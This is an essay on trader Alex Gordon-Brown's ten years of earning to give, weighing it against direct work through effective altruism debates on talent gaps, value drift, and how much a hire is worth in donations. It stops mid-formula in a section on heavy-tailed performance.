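# Alex Gordon-Brown on earning to give versus direct work

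## Gordon-Brown's giving and the debate he joined

Earning to give means choosing or keeping a well-paid job in order to donate a large share of the income. The usual alternative is direct work, a job that aims to do good through its own output, such as research, policy or running a charity. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Its members have disagreed since the early 2010s about which path a capable graduate should take. Alex Gordon-Brown, a trader in London, has earned to give since 2013. He writes as "AGB" on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. His household gave away about £1.5m in ten years. During much of that time, many leading people in the movement thought it needed skilled workers more than money, and he has argued with them in public.

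### Money or people

Effective altruism began largely as advice to donors. GiveWell evaluates charities and recommends a few, and Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a share of their income, normally at least 10%. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, appeared on British television in 2010 to explain why he gave away everything he earned above £18,000. In *10 years of earning to give*, Gordon-Brown (2023) remembers thinking "Pity it'll never catch on" as he watched the programme at his parents' house.

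Some early members took finance jobs because larger salaries would let them donate more and so do more good. Dylan Matthews profiled one of them, Jason Trigg, in *Join Wall Street. Save the World* for the Washington Post. Much of the press attention was negative. The columnist David Brooks warned that people come to resemble those they work beside, so a donor at a hedge fund would gradually care more about the hedge fund and less about malaria.

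A separate objection from inside the movement concerned whether good causes were short of money or of people. A funding-constrained organisation could do much more with more money. The standard example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets and can spend millions of pounds with a staff of a couple of people. A talent-constrained field has money but cannot find suitable people to hire. Research on the safety of artificial intelligence was in that position in 2015, when two university centres had won large grants but were unsure they could find enough good researchers to fill the posts.

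Benjamin Todd built a general case on this distinction in his 2015 article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. He published it at 80,000 Hours, an organisation he co-founded that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Todd defines a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than adding money equal to the worker's salary. Suppose a researcher would cost a laboratory £60,000 a year. The laboratory is short of talent if its director would turn down a £500,000 donation to get that researcher, but not if the director would be just as happy with another £60,000.

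Todd thought that in some fields hiring people is slow and unreliable, so even £500,000 might not be enough to get somebody suitable. The skills can take years to learn. Donors also face what economists call a principal-agent problem: if the people they fund have different aims and do work that is hard to monitor, donors cannot easily tell whether they are doing it well. This is less of a problem with bed nets, because a donor can check whether they arrived.

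Todd gave several kinds of evidence that people had become the scarcer input. Because the movement had looked for places to send money, it had found those and passed over areas such as foreign policy and government, where a philanthropist can buy little but a civil servant may oversee a budget of tens of millions of dollars. Even in the causes that effective altruists already supported, funders seemed to be waiting for someone to fund. GiveWell was ready to recommend any new charity that met its criteria, which would have opened up tens of millions of dollars to that charity. Most organisations working to build the movement reported more trouble with hiring than with fundraising. 80,000 Hours had also asked four biomedical professors how much money they would give up each year to gain one especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two of the four put the figure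 in the millions.

He expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years. Most people earning to give had only just started work, and Todd estimated that their donations would rise about tenfold. Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, might eventually donate as much as $8bn. At a 5% return, that sum earns $400m a year, so Open Philanthropy would have to spend well over $400m a year to use it up. At the time it was granting several tens of millions a year. Todd saw nothing comparable that would increase the number of people able to do direct work.

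The forecast about money rested on fairly simple arithmetic, but the evidence about hiring is harder to apply to an individual career choice, because the professors were valuing an *especially good* researcher, and a trader who leaves finance may not be one. Todd also made significant exceptions. He said that anyone who thinks cash transfers to the world's poorest people are the best thing to support should regard money as the main shortage, because such transfers can absorb enormous sums. He also noted that groups campaigning against factory farming had keen volunteers but not enough money to employ them. Todd granted, too, that anyone can fill a funding gap, whereas each talent gap suits only a few people, and that giving 30% of an income is much easier than giving 30% of a working week.

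People also disagreed about how many should earn to give. Earlier in 2015, four people at 80,000 Hours, including Todd, had estimated what share of altruistic graduates from good universities should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their median answer was 15%. Peter Wildeford (2015), in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give*, written under an earlier surname, suggested 50% and perhaps as much as 80%. Wildeford reasoned from how much donated money each staff member could use. The Against Malaria Foundation can use so much per employee that the movement might need as many as four donors for every direct worker. Todd answered that GiveWell had picked the foundation because it was short of money, not people. Someone who started from GiveWell itself, which had plenty of money but struggled to find good staff, would reach the opposite conclusion. This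 is a good objection to Wildeford's estimate, but it applies equally to an estimate that starts from Todd's favourite cases, because the right share depends on which causes one thinks are best.

By the summer of 2016 the mood had moved far enough that one of the movement's founders worried about overcorrection. William MacAskill (2016), in *Should you switch away from earning to give?*, agreed that additional money mattered less because the movement had already raised so much. But only 10% of those at its main conference planned to earn to give in the long term, which was below even the 15% figure. In an informal survey there, organisations described themselves as only slightly more short of people than of funds. (MacAskill disclosed an interest: he ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, which relied heavily on such donors.)

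MacAskill's main concern was that the wrong people would switch, which he illustrated with an example of comparative advantage. Jane can donate $100,000 a year or write eight research papers. Joe can donate $50,000 or write three papers of the same quality. Jane is better at both, but she gives up eight papers for every $100,000 she donates, while Joe gives up only six. So Joe should earn and Jane should do research. MacAskill named quantitative traders, who use mathematical models to trade, as people likely to have a strong comparative advantage in earning, and advised them to wait a year or two before changing course. Todd's list of people who should still earn to give had also included those with a very good fit for quantitative trading and those already partway down the path and doing well. Gordon-Brown was a quantitative trader three years into his career. Both men's public advice gave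 him good reason to stay, although the general message around him was that more people should leave.

80,000 Hours later added two notes at the top of Todd's article. In the first, from April 2019, it accepted that the phrase "talent gaps" had caused confusion and said it was more useful to discuss the specific skills a problem needs. The original definition had referred to a *type* of talent. Without that qualification, a reader could easily conclude that any able person who left a well-paid job would be in demand. In the second, from August 2021, it directed readers to newer figures on the balance of money and people. Todd had predicted a funding overhang, meaning more committed money than donors can currently spend well. He wrote in *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) that he had wondered for a while whether the trend was reversing, because no new donor had appeared on the scale of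 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money. Donors' assets then earned very high returns for several years.

The organisation never dropped the path altogether. It still publishes a guide, *Earning to give in quantitative trading*, which points out that a successful trader can be an "angel donor", supporting promising projects before larger funders do.

### Where Gordon-Brown sets out his views

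Gordon-Brown gave his first long public account in a 2017 interview, *Alex Gordon-Brown on making millions for charity each year*, the fifth episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had then been trading for three and a half years and had donated hundreds of thousands of pounds. Much of his conversation with the host, Rob Wiblin, is about what traders do, how to become one, and what the job pays ($300,000 to $10m a year after five to ten years, depending on performance). They also discuss how he chooses charities and whether any colleagues have joined him in giving.

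The November 2023 post is more personal and more critical of the movement. He wrote it to report how the early speculation about earning to give had turned out in his own case, and it covers his work, spending, savings, donations and relations with other effective altruists. A year later it was the second most upvoted post in the Forum's history. The third source is *AMA* ("ask me anything"), a December 2024 thread in which he answered questions from Forum readers. It has his most direct answers on who should earn to give, what a new hire is worth, and when to donate.

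Much of the rest is in short comments under other people's posts. An older copy of AGB's Forum profile lists two posts and 259 comments. Many of the comments are replies to a particular claim, and some of their figures are guesses, so they are best read with the original question in mind. They can still contain a complete argument. In one, Gordon-Brown considers a proposed charity with a 40% chance of being twice as good as whatever donors would otherwise fund and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. He would very likely want it to start, even though its expected value is only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of the alternative, provided that the founders can tell when it is failing and will stop.

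Some invented numbers show why. If the trial costs £1m and donors add £10m only after it succeeds, expected spending is £1m + 0.4 × £10m = £5m. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 2 × £11m, or as much good as £8.8m would do elsewhere. This result depends entirely on the founders' willingness to stop if the trial fails, and he says he has usually declined to give when he did not trust founders to do so.

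### Career and donations

A finance internship in 2012 raised Gordon-Brown's estimate of what he could earn from about £50,000 a year to about £200,000. When he left university in 2013, he took the Giving What We Can pledge, promising 20% of his income and privately aiming to give far more. He went to work at Jane Street, a trading firm, where he mostly improved the pricing of exchange-traded funds, which let investors buy a broad basket of shares in a single purchase. He later moved to a hedge fund. A serious career setback in 2018 had a very large effect on his income and on what he could give.

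Earning to give makes little sense if the job does enough harm to offset the donations. In the podcast, Gordon-Brown argued that trading is very probably good for the world, because firms like his stand ready to buy and sell when others want to, which helps prices carry information. He accepted that one more trader might now add little, since markets are already fast and liquid. Wiblin was less confident but leaned the same way. In the *AMA*, Gordon-Brown said the best objection was that, to a layperson, his work looks much like the activity that caused the 2008 financial crisis. He answered that regulators have since pushed many risks out of banks that governments would have to rescue and into hedge funds and trading firms, which should have no claim on public money. He is more comfortable with this view than he was in 2017 because more time has passed without another such crisis. These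 crises are rare, so that is only modest evidence, and he allows that he may come to regret some of his more recent work.

By late 2023 he and his wife had donated £1.5m, which was 46% of their combined gross income over the decade. They had also paid about £700,000 in tax, spent £550,000 and put £550,000 into savings and pensions. The figures, which Gordon-Brown describes as rounded and indicative, add up to £3.3m. The tax bill is low for such an income because donors in Britain can deduct gifts from their taxable income. Gordon-Brown roughly calculates that a person with a salary of £250,000 who lives on £45,000 can donate about £185,000 and pay only about £20,000 in tax.

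Two thirds of the total went to four recipients, which each received close to £250,000: Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, the Against Malaria Foundation and the funds that GiveWell manages. About £150,000 more went to Ambitious Impact, which helps people start charities, along with its predecessors and the charities it has launched. About 50% of the money went to global poverty, 45% to community building (work that recruits, advises or supports people who want to do good effectively) and 5% to everything else. The split varied each year, mainly because he adjusted his community-building gifts to what other funders were doing. He spends around 50 hours a year on these decisions.

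This split affects how far Todd's argument applied to him. Half of the money went to the area where Todd agreed that some programmes could absorb far more funding. The other half went largely to community building, which Todd considered short of people. This included 80,000 Hours itself, whose career advice steered other people towards direct work. He gave to it between 2014 and 2018, so he was a donor both when Todd published the case for less earning to give and when Wiblin interviewed him.

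## The case from what donors would otherwise do

Todd and MacAskill compared a donor with the researcher or charity worker that the same person might become. Gordon-Brown thinks this is usually the wrong comparison for people like him, meaning science and maths graduates from elite universities and privileged backgrounds. Among the rest of that group, he sees a fair amount of frivolous spending and little attention to other ways of doing good. He wrote in 2023 that the real choice is less between a "banker who donates" and a "doctor" than between a "banker who donates" and a "banker".

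Gordon-Brown likes trading and is good at it. He says it closely resembles what he does in his spare time, playing games and winning by finding and exploiting inconsistencies in other people's beliefs. He would therefore probably have gone into finance even if he had never planned to give anything away. In that case, his decision to donate changed where his money went without depriving the world of a doctor or a researcher. Most of the good his gifts do would not have happened otherwise, and the main sacrifice is the spending and leisure he gave up.

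Gordon-Brown's account of his own case is believable. Before he heard of earning to give, he thought he could either do something useful and be miserable, or work in finance and be happy but worthless. The idea removed his guilt about a career he already wanted. When a reader of the *AMA* asked whether he passed up better-paid jobs, he answered that he was not acting very differently from how he would if he did not donate. He likes money and would rather have more, but sometimes getting it would require too much personal sacrifice.

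However, he had not been planning a full career in finance. He meant to concentrate on work in his twenties, retire by 30 and perhaps volunteer after that. Some of his later donations therefore come from years he would not otherwise have worked, and the value of any volunteering he would have done has to be subtracted from the good his donations do.

### From one trader to his peers

Many critics imagine that a person who earns to give longs for meaningful work but has reluctantly concluded that money matters more. Gordon-Brown says this is not true of him and doubts that it is true of even 20% of people who earn to give. He strongly suspects that anyone who feels this way should stop.

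Gordon-Brown's 20% is a guess with no survey behind it, though a little evidence supports it. In its summary of the 2017 interview, 80,000 Hours said that most staff at quantitative trading firms were very satisfied and that turnover was very low. Another trader, replying to Gordon-Brown in 2023, wrote that there was "no way" they would have become a doctor or founded a charity, and that they were really "Earning & Giving". But this evidence comes from people who stayed in finance. If reluctant donors leave after two or three years, those who remain will mostly be content, and his guess could be right about current donors but far too low for people just starting.

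Enjoying a job also does not settle what someone would otherwise do. Jane, in MacAskill's example, might love trading and still be willing to write research papers if persuaded that they mattered more. Gordon-Brown's comparison is strongest as a reply to critics outside the movement who ask why a donor is not a doctor, because most people in finance were never going to be doctors. It is weaker as a reply to Todd, who wrote for people already committed to using their careers to do good. Many of them could realistically have chosen direct work.

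Gordon-Brown was in both groups at different times. As a student he was heading for finance anyway. A few years later he was active in the effective altruism movement, and he says he upended his career in 2018 for reasons connected with it. Someone willing to do that might also have left trading altogether. The comparison therefore describes his first career choice better than his later decisions to stay.

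Large donors might also have given the money without any encouragement. Giving What We Can has asked its pledgers roughly this, and Aidan Whitfield (2025) reported the results in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*. Pledgers said how much of their giving they thought would not have happened if they had never encountered the organisation. In two surveys, the largest donors estimated around 40%, and smaller donors between 55% and 70%. The top group in one survey gave an average of $120,000 in 2023 and credited the organisation with 41% of it.

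These figures are respondents' guesses about what they would otherwise have given, and people who answer such surveys may be unusually keen. The question also covered only one organisation, and without it, another part of the movement might have led a donor to give the same money. Even so, the figures are a reason not to assume that rich donors would otherwise have given nothing. Gordon-Brown gives effective altruism more credit than the typical large donor gives Giving What We Can. He says he probably would not have donated "anything like as much" without it.

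### Whether finance wears down the commitment

The comparison fails if a donor gradually becomes an ordinary banker, because the donations stop. David Brooks predicted this kind of change in his warning about hedge funds and malaria. In the June 2013 column, which the Las Vegas Sun reprinted, he argued that every activity changes the brain a little, so when people's daily work is far from their original purpose, their purpose gradually shifts towards the work.

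Brooks also objected that a person who chooses a dull job for the sake of distant strangers may come to love humanity in general but not the particular people nearby. The objection Brooks considered most important was that such a person becomes a means of redistributing wealth, when a human life is also an end in itself. Brooks wrote that most people want work that they enjoy and that makes them better people.

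Both objections are much weaker if the donor enjoys the job. Brooks warned against a profession that "doesn't arouse your everyday passion", and Gordon-Brown would give reluctant donors much the same advice. Brooks's belief that work should also improve a person's character is harder to answer, and it can't be settled by looking at how much someone has donated.

The first objection is easier to test. Gordon-Brown had shared a version of the worry. He expected that colleagues with expensive holidays and phones would make it hard to keep his own spending down, so he tracked his household's spending for ten years. It rose a great deal in cash terms. He then adjusted for inflation and for family size, since the first year covers him alone and the last covers a couple with three children.

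He adjusted for family size using equivalised income, a method that statistical agencies use. It counts the first adult as 1, each additional person over 14 as 0.5 and each younger child as 0.3. With three children under 14, his household counts as 1 + 0.5 + (3 × 0.3) = 2.4. Dividing the family's spending by 2.4 gives about £40,000 a year, which implies actual spending of about £96,000. For housing, he used an estimate of what the family would pay in rent, because mortgage and repair costs vary from year to year.

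On this measure the rise is much smaller, and he concludes that the household probably spends more because it is larger. The pattern over time also matches his memory of paying no attention to spending in his first few years of work, cutting back sharply in 2018 and letting it grow again in the two or three years before he wrote. An equivalised £40,000 puts the family somewhere between the 85th and 95th percentiles of British households, depending on the dataset, while its income is in the top 1%, so it lives comfortably but spends well below what it could afford.

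This is decent evidence that a trader can spend ten years among highly paid colleagues without adopting their standard of living. It is weaker evidence of commitment, since a person can live modestly and save the difference. The share of income donated is a better test, and his ten-year average of 46% is far above the 20% he pledged. But an average can hide a decline, and he says his motivation did fall for a time.

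The record of one man who chose to publish it is also no evidence of how often other donors drift, since people who gave up after three years have little reason to write about it. Joey Savoie (2018), in *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, looked back at 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement and kept in touch with. Sixteen had been giving about half their income or making a comparable commitment through work, and nine of them still were five years later. Of the 22 people with a commitment closer to 10%, only eight had kept it up. The sample is small and informal, and Savoie thought it might understate the problem because he tended to stay friends with the more dedicated people.

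Most of those who left the 50% group stayed involved at a lower level. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, worked out from Savoie's later comments that only about two of the 16 had dropped out completely, while the other five who left had moved down to around 10%. Combining this sample with several others, Todd estimated that about 10% of highly engaged people with friends or colleagues in the movement would become less involved over five years. He guessed 40% for people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge but were not otherwise very involved.

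An analysis of the movement's 2018 survey had suggested that about 40% of pledgers were not giving their 10%. Gordon-Brown pointed out that the survey asked about calendar years, while British donors plan around a tax year that begins in April, so somebody who gives steadily might seem to give 13% one year and 8% the next. His best guess was that 73% of the pledgers in the survey were keeping their promise and about a quarter were not, with a 90% confidence interval of 45% to 88% for the share keeping it.

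Newer figures are worse. Whitfield found that only about 30% of people who take the 10% pledge are still recording donations with Giving What We Can five years later. Recording is optional, but surveys of people who had stopped recording did not suggest that most were still giving.

Drift is common, as Brooks feared, but these numbers cover people in all sorts of jobs, so they do not show that finance causes it. In the 2018 survey, pledgers who were earning to give were more likely to keep the pledge than those working for charities or in research. That comparison is somewhat biased against Brooks's view, because people who stop donating presumably stop describing themselves as earning to give.

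In the *AMA*, Gordon-Brown put his yearly chance of value drift, even with precautions, above the yearly return he would expect from shares after inflation. If that return is 5%, someone with a 5% yearly risk has only about a 60% chance of going ten years without drifting (0.95^10). His own ten years of giving are consistent with a risk that large.

### The community as a defence, and then a drain

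Gordon-Brown largely accepts Brooks's claim that people become like those around them, but replies that people can choose who they spend time with outside work. He got involved in effective altruism mainly for this reason. Almost everyone else he knew, from his parents to his neighbours, regarded his giving with curious fascination. In the movement he met people who gave more than he did and thought well of him for giving, which made him feel less weird for trying.

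Gordon-Brown did not need much from it. He was working 60 to 70 hours a week when he started out, so a long course of study would have been too much, and his first contacts were casual social events and early conferences. The strongest influence he describes is other traders. Some were donating 65% of their income or more, and he began to ask himself why he could not do the same, or at least get closer. He thinks this pressure is mostly healthy among very high earners, as long as they put it on themselves and not on each other.

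In his review, Todd also expected social ties to be the most important protection against dropping out. Ten of the 69 people on the attendance list for a 2014 weekend retreat had left the movement six years later, including only one of the 24 speakers. But the speakers were probably more committed to begin with, and 20 of them were working at effective altruist organisations by 2020, so the gap does not isolate the effect of friendships in the movement.

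Gordon-Brown says the benefit later shrank. The movement focused more on professional networking, which was of little use to him. He saw people get away with bad behaviour. Members also increasingly treated earning to give as strange, especially in person, which removed his main reason for taking part. He describes being tempted to reply, "You think my money is worthless? I guess I'll keep it then". He thinks he partly gave in to this temptation around 2021, and he put some distance between himself and the movement to stay motivated.

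Gordon-Brown's view of what donors would otherwise do matters most when judging the effect of telling them that money is plentiful. Movement leaders who say this presumably hope that some donors will switch to direct work. But a donor who would otherwise be an ordinary banker will respond to discouragement by keeping more of the money, not by becoming a researcher. The message could still do good overall if it moves enough other people into work that suits them, and Gordon-Brown does not estimate how many it moved in each direction.

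By December 2024 he had a more specific complaint. He said in the *AMA* that members of the movement were mostly nice about his choices, particularly online, and pointed to donors like him when outsiders attacked effective altruism. But some of these same people and groups, he said, had spent several years trying to get him to stop earning to give, or at least to stop donating to charities that GiveWell recommends. He wrote that he gives in spite of them and that "any lives I save aren't theirs to claim". Their efforts had hurt his motivation, and he had mostly dealt with that by talking to them less.

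Gordon-Brown objected to praise from people who privately thought his choices were dumb. He understood the incentive, since many of them needed donations, but he would have preferred that they say nothing. He named nobody, so his account can't be compared with theirs. He was not asking for agreement, and he thinks a movement like this has to keep raising questions whose answers may challenge people's life choices. He suggested that donors support each other more and look to the wider movement less.

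### What he gave up

Gordon-Brown wrote in 2023 that he could already have retired if the couple had kept the £1.5m. He thinks he could have retired several years earlier if the 2018 upheaval had not happened either. He says he cannot find any moral or practical argument that the freedom to retire would have been worth more than what the donations accomplished. He also says that the world would be better if he gave more, but that he chooses not to.

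A donor's sacrifice is fairly easy to see. In *Accounting for Foregone Pay*, Jeff Kaufman (2023) contrasted Gordon-Brown's clear record of income and donations with someone who takes a lower-paid job to do good. If that person earns $100,000 and could get an offer of $300,000, they seem to be giving up $200,000 a year. But if they had spent the intervening years in a corporate career, they might be earning $600,000 by now, or they might have failed to win promotion or left for a more pleasant job anyway. Kaufman added that even Gordon-Brown's case is less clear than it looks, because the change in 2018 lowered his later earnings and the donation total leaves that out.

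He also burned out in 2018. Burnout is very damaging because it can change the whole path of a career as well as taking months of work, and for someone earning to give this affects every later donation. In the *AMA* he recalled dealing with four separate difficulties, each of which he could probably have handled on its own. He advises becoming defensive after the first or second, much as an athlete with concussion should avoid a second blow. He also mentions the subtler risk that he will have little reason to earn more if tax and donations together take too much of each extra pound.

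### Whether trading does harm

The social value of trading also matters less if the comparison is between a banker who donates and one who doesn't. If Gordon-Brown would have been a trader anyway, any harm from his work would have happened without the donations too, so it is not a reason against donating. Any such harm matters more for a student who enters finance because of earning to give, and for the years Gordon-Brown has worked past 30, when he had planned to retire.

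He has never relied on this defence, because he thinks the work is useful. In 2017 he compared trading firms to ordinary businesses. A shop moves goods between places, and a trading firm in effect moves them between times, by holding what it buys until someone else wants it.

When Gordon-Brown started at Jane Street, hardly anyone he met outside the firm knew what an exchange-traded fund was or saw the point of one. By 2024, nearly all the British personal finance advice he saw mentioned them as a cheap and simple option, and he was content to have been "a very small part" of that. The questioner replied that finance could be said to have solved a problem it had created, expensive mutual funds, but thought this was also how a competitive market should work. The spread of these funds is good evidence that they are useful, but little evidence of how much one more person pricing them added.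 Gordon-Brown had already conceded that this might not be much.

Gordon-Brown's answer to the comparison with the 2008 crisis depends partly on firms like Jane Street having better incentives than the big banks to police themselves. There is now some reason to doubt that claim. In July 2025 India's securities regulator accused Jane Street of making unlawful gains of about $570m, as Outlook Business reported in *Jane Street Barred From India's Securities Market, Here's What It Means*. The alleged method included large, aggressive trades near the end of the day, which can move the closing prices that determine what other contracts pay out. The trades in question ran from August 2023 to May 2025, and Gordon-Brown had left the firm by November 2023.

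Jane Street denies manipulating the market (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The dispute was still before an appeal tribunal in October 2026, when the regulator said the firm should explain its trades instead of asking for more documents (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). Even if the regulator wins, the case would differ from 2008, because the alleged victims are other investors and no government has had to rescue the firm. But it would mean that some of the firm's profits came from distorting prices, while Gordon-Brown's argument for trading rests on the idea that such firms make prices more accurate.

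## How much a hire is worth in donations

Someone who has a real chance of direct work, and would otherwise donate, needs to know how much difference they would make in the job. One way to express this in money is to imagine that a charity's chosen candidate offers to stay in finance and donate every year instead, so the charity hires its next-best applicant. Hiring the first candidate is worth the smallest yearly donation that would leave the charity just as well off. The salary doesn't affect this figure, because the charity pays somebody either way. The figure can be small even for an important job if the next applicant would do it nearly as well.

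### Cost or value, whichever is lower

In the *AMA*, a reader asked Gordon-Brown to guess this figure for organisations that depend on funders such as Open Philanthropy. He began by saying that it should be the lower of what that type of talent costs to get and what it is worth. He compared this to clean water, which is worth thousands of dollars a year to him. If someone came to his door offering a year's supply for $1,000, he would tell them to stop wasting his time, because he can get it far more cheaply.

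Suppose a charity advertises a post at £50,000, and its favourite candidate would do £300,000 more good each year than the next applicant. If a salary of £80,000 would have attracted several people as good as the favourite, the charity can make up for losing that candidate by spending another £30,000 a year, plus any pay rises it then owes existing staff. A yearly donation larger than that total would leave the charity better off, even if the donation was less than £300,000.

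Employers can't easily tell who would have come for £80,000, because people put off by the pay never apply. Gordon-Brown thinks this happens more than employers realise, partly because admitting to turning down more useful work over money is low-status in effective altruism. When another reader asked for his own price, he said he might take direct work that suited his skills for about £45,000 if everything else about the job were right, and in practice for 125% to 250% of that, or roughly £56,000 to £112,000. He warned that these figures depend on his savings and expenses and are a poor guide to anyone else's price.

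Gordon-Brown mostly doesn't consider a charity funding-constrained once its salaries are so high that raising them would draw "sideways glances". At that point more money doesn't bring in more applicants, so the cost of talent is almost infinite and only its value matters, which can be very high. He thought Open Philanthropy was perhaps in this position. For an employer that could still raise salaries if it had the money, he thought a hire's worth in donations "struggles to make it out of low six figures". He allowed exceptions for jobs that need a very specific combination of skills and experience, such as senior leadership at the movement's central organisations.

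Mark Xu, in *Money Can't (Easily) Buy Talent*, gives reasons the cost might rise steeply well before that limit. He compares people to memory cards. A 512-gigabyte card cost $65, and one with twice the capacity cost $330. A card better than anything on sale might be impossible to buy. Similarly, two decent researchers may not replace one excellent one. Trading firms also compete for some of the same people. If each could earn $1m a year in finance, $10bn would pay for only 10,000 years of research, or about 250 careers. Some very talented people care so much about their present work that no salary would persuade them to leave.

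Staff at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, replied that money had let them hire researchers and that more money would let them hire many more. One critic answered that Rethink Priorities was hiring from a pool of people that other groups had built up. Another commenter pointed out that brilliant historians rarely have alternatives paying more than $90,000, so one person in finance might fund five to ten people like them. Xu conceded that this slightly undermined his argument. The cost of replacing somebody therefore depends on what similar people could earn elsewhere, and Gordon-Brown's estimate of low six figures is easier to believe for a historian than for someone a hedge fund would hire.

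Employers can also make talent expensive by being choosy. The Forum post *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* discusses 80,000 Hours' claim that a lack of senior managers is holding back AI safety organisations more than a lack of money. Its author asks why these organisations don't simply hire experienced people, and suggests that they often want only managers who already belong to the effective altruism movement. If so, a charity could lower its costs by looking more widely, though it might then need more time to make sure new managers shared its aims.

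### Why the estimates differ so much

The reader who asked Gordon-Brown for a figure had already collected two. Abraham Rowe, who co-founded the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, said that if forced to guess, he would say the gap between the person hired and the best rejected candidate was worth under $10,000 a year for many junior roles and perhaps over $50,000 for mid-level and senior ones.

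Joey Savoie, who runs Ambitious Impact, estimated that one additional charity founder is worth about $1m a year in donations. He had said that starting a charity costs his organisation around $150,000, plus $150,000 in seed funding, and that the charity may then need $300,000 a year for three more years. He thought the $1m figure could be halved for animal welfare or mental health, doubled for global health and quadrupled for charities that support the movement. A founder in the top third might be worth twice the average.

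Rowe and Savoie were measuring different things. When the reader asked whether the $1m compared a founder with the best person rejected or with nobody, Savoie said nobody, because his programme would not accept the next person down the list. Rowe's employer, by contrast, would have filled the job anyway. Savoie also gave a lower figure in *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*, a thread from September 2025. Asked how much a potential applicant would have to be donating before he would advise them to carry on donating instead of applying, he said the choice becomes unclear at $200,000 to $500,000 a year. He didn't explain why this was lower than $1m, but one possible reason is that an applicant can't be sure of getting a place.

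Todd gives the highest numbers. In his 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, he wrote that he would typically prefer one more person in a junior or supporting role to one more donor giving $400,000 to $4m a year. If the person could lead a large project, evaluate grants or find new ways to spend money well, the donation would usually have to exceed $3m, and often $10m, for him to prefer it. He stressed that these figures vary hugely with how well the person suits the job.

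Todd was thinking mainly of work on the long-term future and on building the effective altruism movement, which he estimated had about $46bn committed to it at the time. An extra grantmaker could then release millions of dollars that would otherwise have stayed invested, while an extra donor would have added to the unspent money. His figures are high partly because he thought an extra dollar did little good, so they would fall if money became scarce, even if the workers were just as productive. In the same article, he valued the labour of the movement's members at $50,000 to $500,000 a year on average, and noted that a few outliers account for much of this.

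People who hire also disagree about how good the runner-up usually is. A recruiter with more than six years' experience at the Centre for Effective Altruism could not remember the top two candidates ever being indistinguishable, and guessed that the best might have twice the impact of the second. Someone who had hired for about 20 operations roles at another effective altruist organisation thought around 15 of them had an alternative candidate worth hiring. The second person suspected that the centre screened more heavily for shared values, which would leave fewer good alternatives. They also pointed out that tests and interviews predict later performance only moderately well, and that an employer never finds out how the rejected candidate would have done.

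These numbers are fragile, even when someone tries to calculate them carefully. The Animal Welfare Fund, which makes grants to animal charities, was hiring a manager to take work off its senior staff. One of the people involved assumed that the best candidate would save senior staff 1,820 hours a year and the second-best half as many, each at a cost of $120,000. She first estimated that it would take about $873,000 a year to offset losing the best candidate, but she had mistaken a difference of $66 *per hour* for one of 66 *hours*.

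After a reader caught the error, she estimated that the fund could find perhaps 20 to 30 more grants a year, which would take senior staff 400 to 800 hours. The second-best candidate would free up 910 hours, enough for all of them. The reader concluded that the best candidate was worth only about $60,000 more, the value of the extra 910 hours that candidate would free up, at $66 each. The calculation assumes that the second candidate is half as good, so the $60,000 is only an illustration, but it is close to Rowe's guess for senior roles.

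### A donor on £250,000

By comparison, the donor in Gordon-Brown's tax example could give £185,000 a year, or about $235,000 at $1.27 to the pound, roughly the rate when he answered the reader's question. If the donor instead takes a job that someone else would have filled, direct work does more good only if the donor is worth over $235,000 a year more than that other person.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly donation | Better choice for this donor |
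|---|---|---|---|
| Rowe, junior roles | Person hired and best person rejected | Under $10,000 | Earning to give |
| Rowe, mid-level and senior roles | Person hired and best person rejected | Over $50,000 | Unclear, as he gave no upper limit |
| Animal Welfare Fund, corrected | Best candidate and one half as good | About $60,000 | Earning to give |
| Gordon-Brown | A hire and the cost or value of similar talent | Low six figures at most, with exceptions | Usually earning to give, but close at the top of the range |
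| Savoie, 2025 | Applying to found a charity and continuing to donate | $200,000 to $500,000 | Unclear |
| Savoie, average founder | One more founder and none | About $1m | Direct work |
| Todd, junior and supporting roles, 2021 | One more worker and one more donor | $400,000 to $4m | Direct work |
| Todd, leadership roles, 2021 | One more leader and one more donor | Over $3m, often over $10m | Direct work |

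If nobody else would have filled the job, the charity also has to pay a salary it would otherwise have saved. A £60,000 salary raises the threshold to £245,000, or about $311,000. Savoie's estimate for the average founder and Todd's estimates are still above that. Gordon-Brown's household gave away about £150,000 a year on average, so the comparison gives much the same result for him.

Direct work compares much better for somebody on an ordinary professional salary. A software engineer who gives £15,000 a year, or about $19,000, would do more good by switching if the hire were worth more than that in donations. Even Rowe's minimum for a senior role is more than twice that amount, although his figure for junior roles still favours staying in software. The case for earning to give is therefore much stronger for a trader than for most donors, as MacAskill's advice about comparative advantage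 implied.

None of these figures accounts for the chance of failing to get the job. Todd did make a rough adjustment for leadership roles, estimating that someone with a 10% chance of succeeding could value the attempt at $300,000 to $2m a year, which is still more than the trader gives. But that result depends on his 2021 values. If such a leader were worth $1m a year, a 10% chance would be worth $100,000, and the trader should stay.

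### Heavy-tailed performance

The gap between a first choice and a runner-up depends on how much people differ. Daniel and Todd reported in *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021) that the top 0.5% of companies backed by Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, made up more than two thirds of the total market value. The top 1% of bestselling authors stayed on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times longer than the median bestselling author. Readers could easily conclude from these figures that a charity should do almost anything to get the best candidate.

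Gordon-Brown, writing as AGB, objected to the term "heavy-tailed", which has two meanings. In ordinary use, it means that a few people account for much of the total. In mathematics, it describes how quickly the chance of an extreme result falls as the result gets larger, and a distribution can be heavy-tailed in this sense even if the top 1% do little better than everyone else.

His main example is the log-normal distribution, which tends to appear when many independent factors multiply together. A person's output is log-normal if its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation of that bell curve, σ, measures how much people differ. The share of total output that comes from the top 1% is

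Φ(σ − 2.326)

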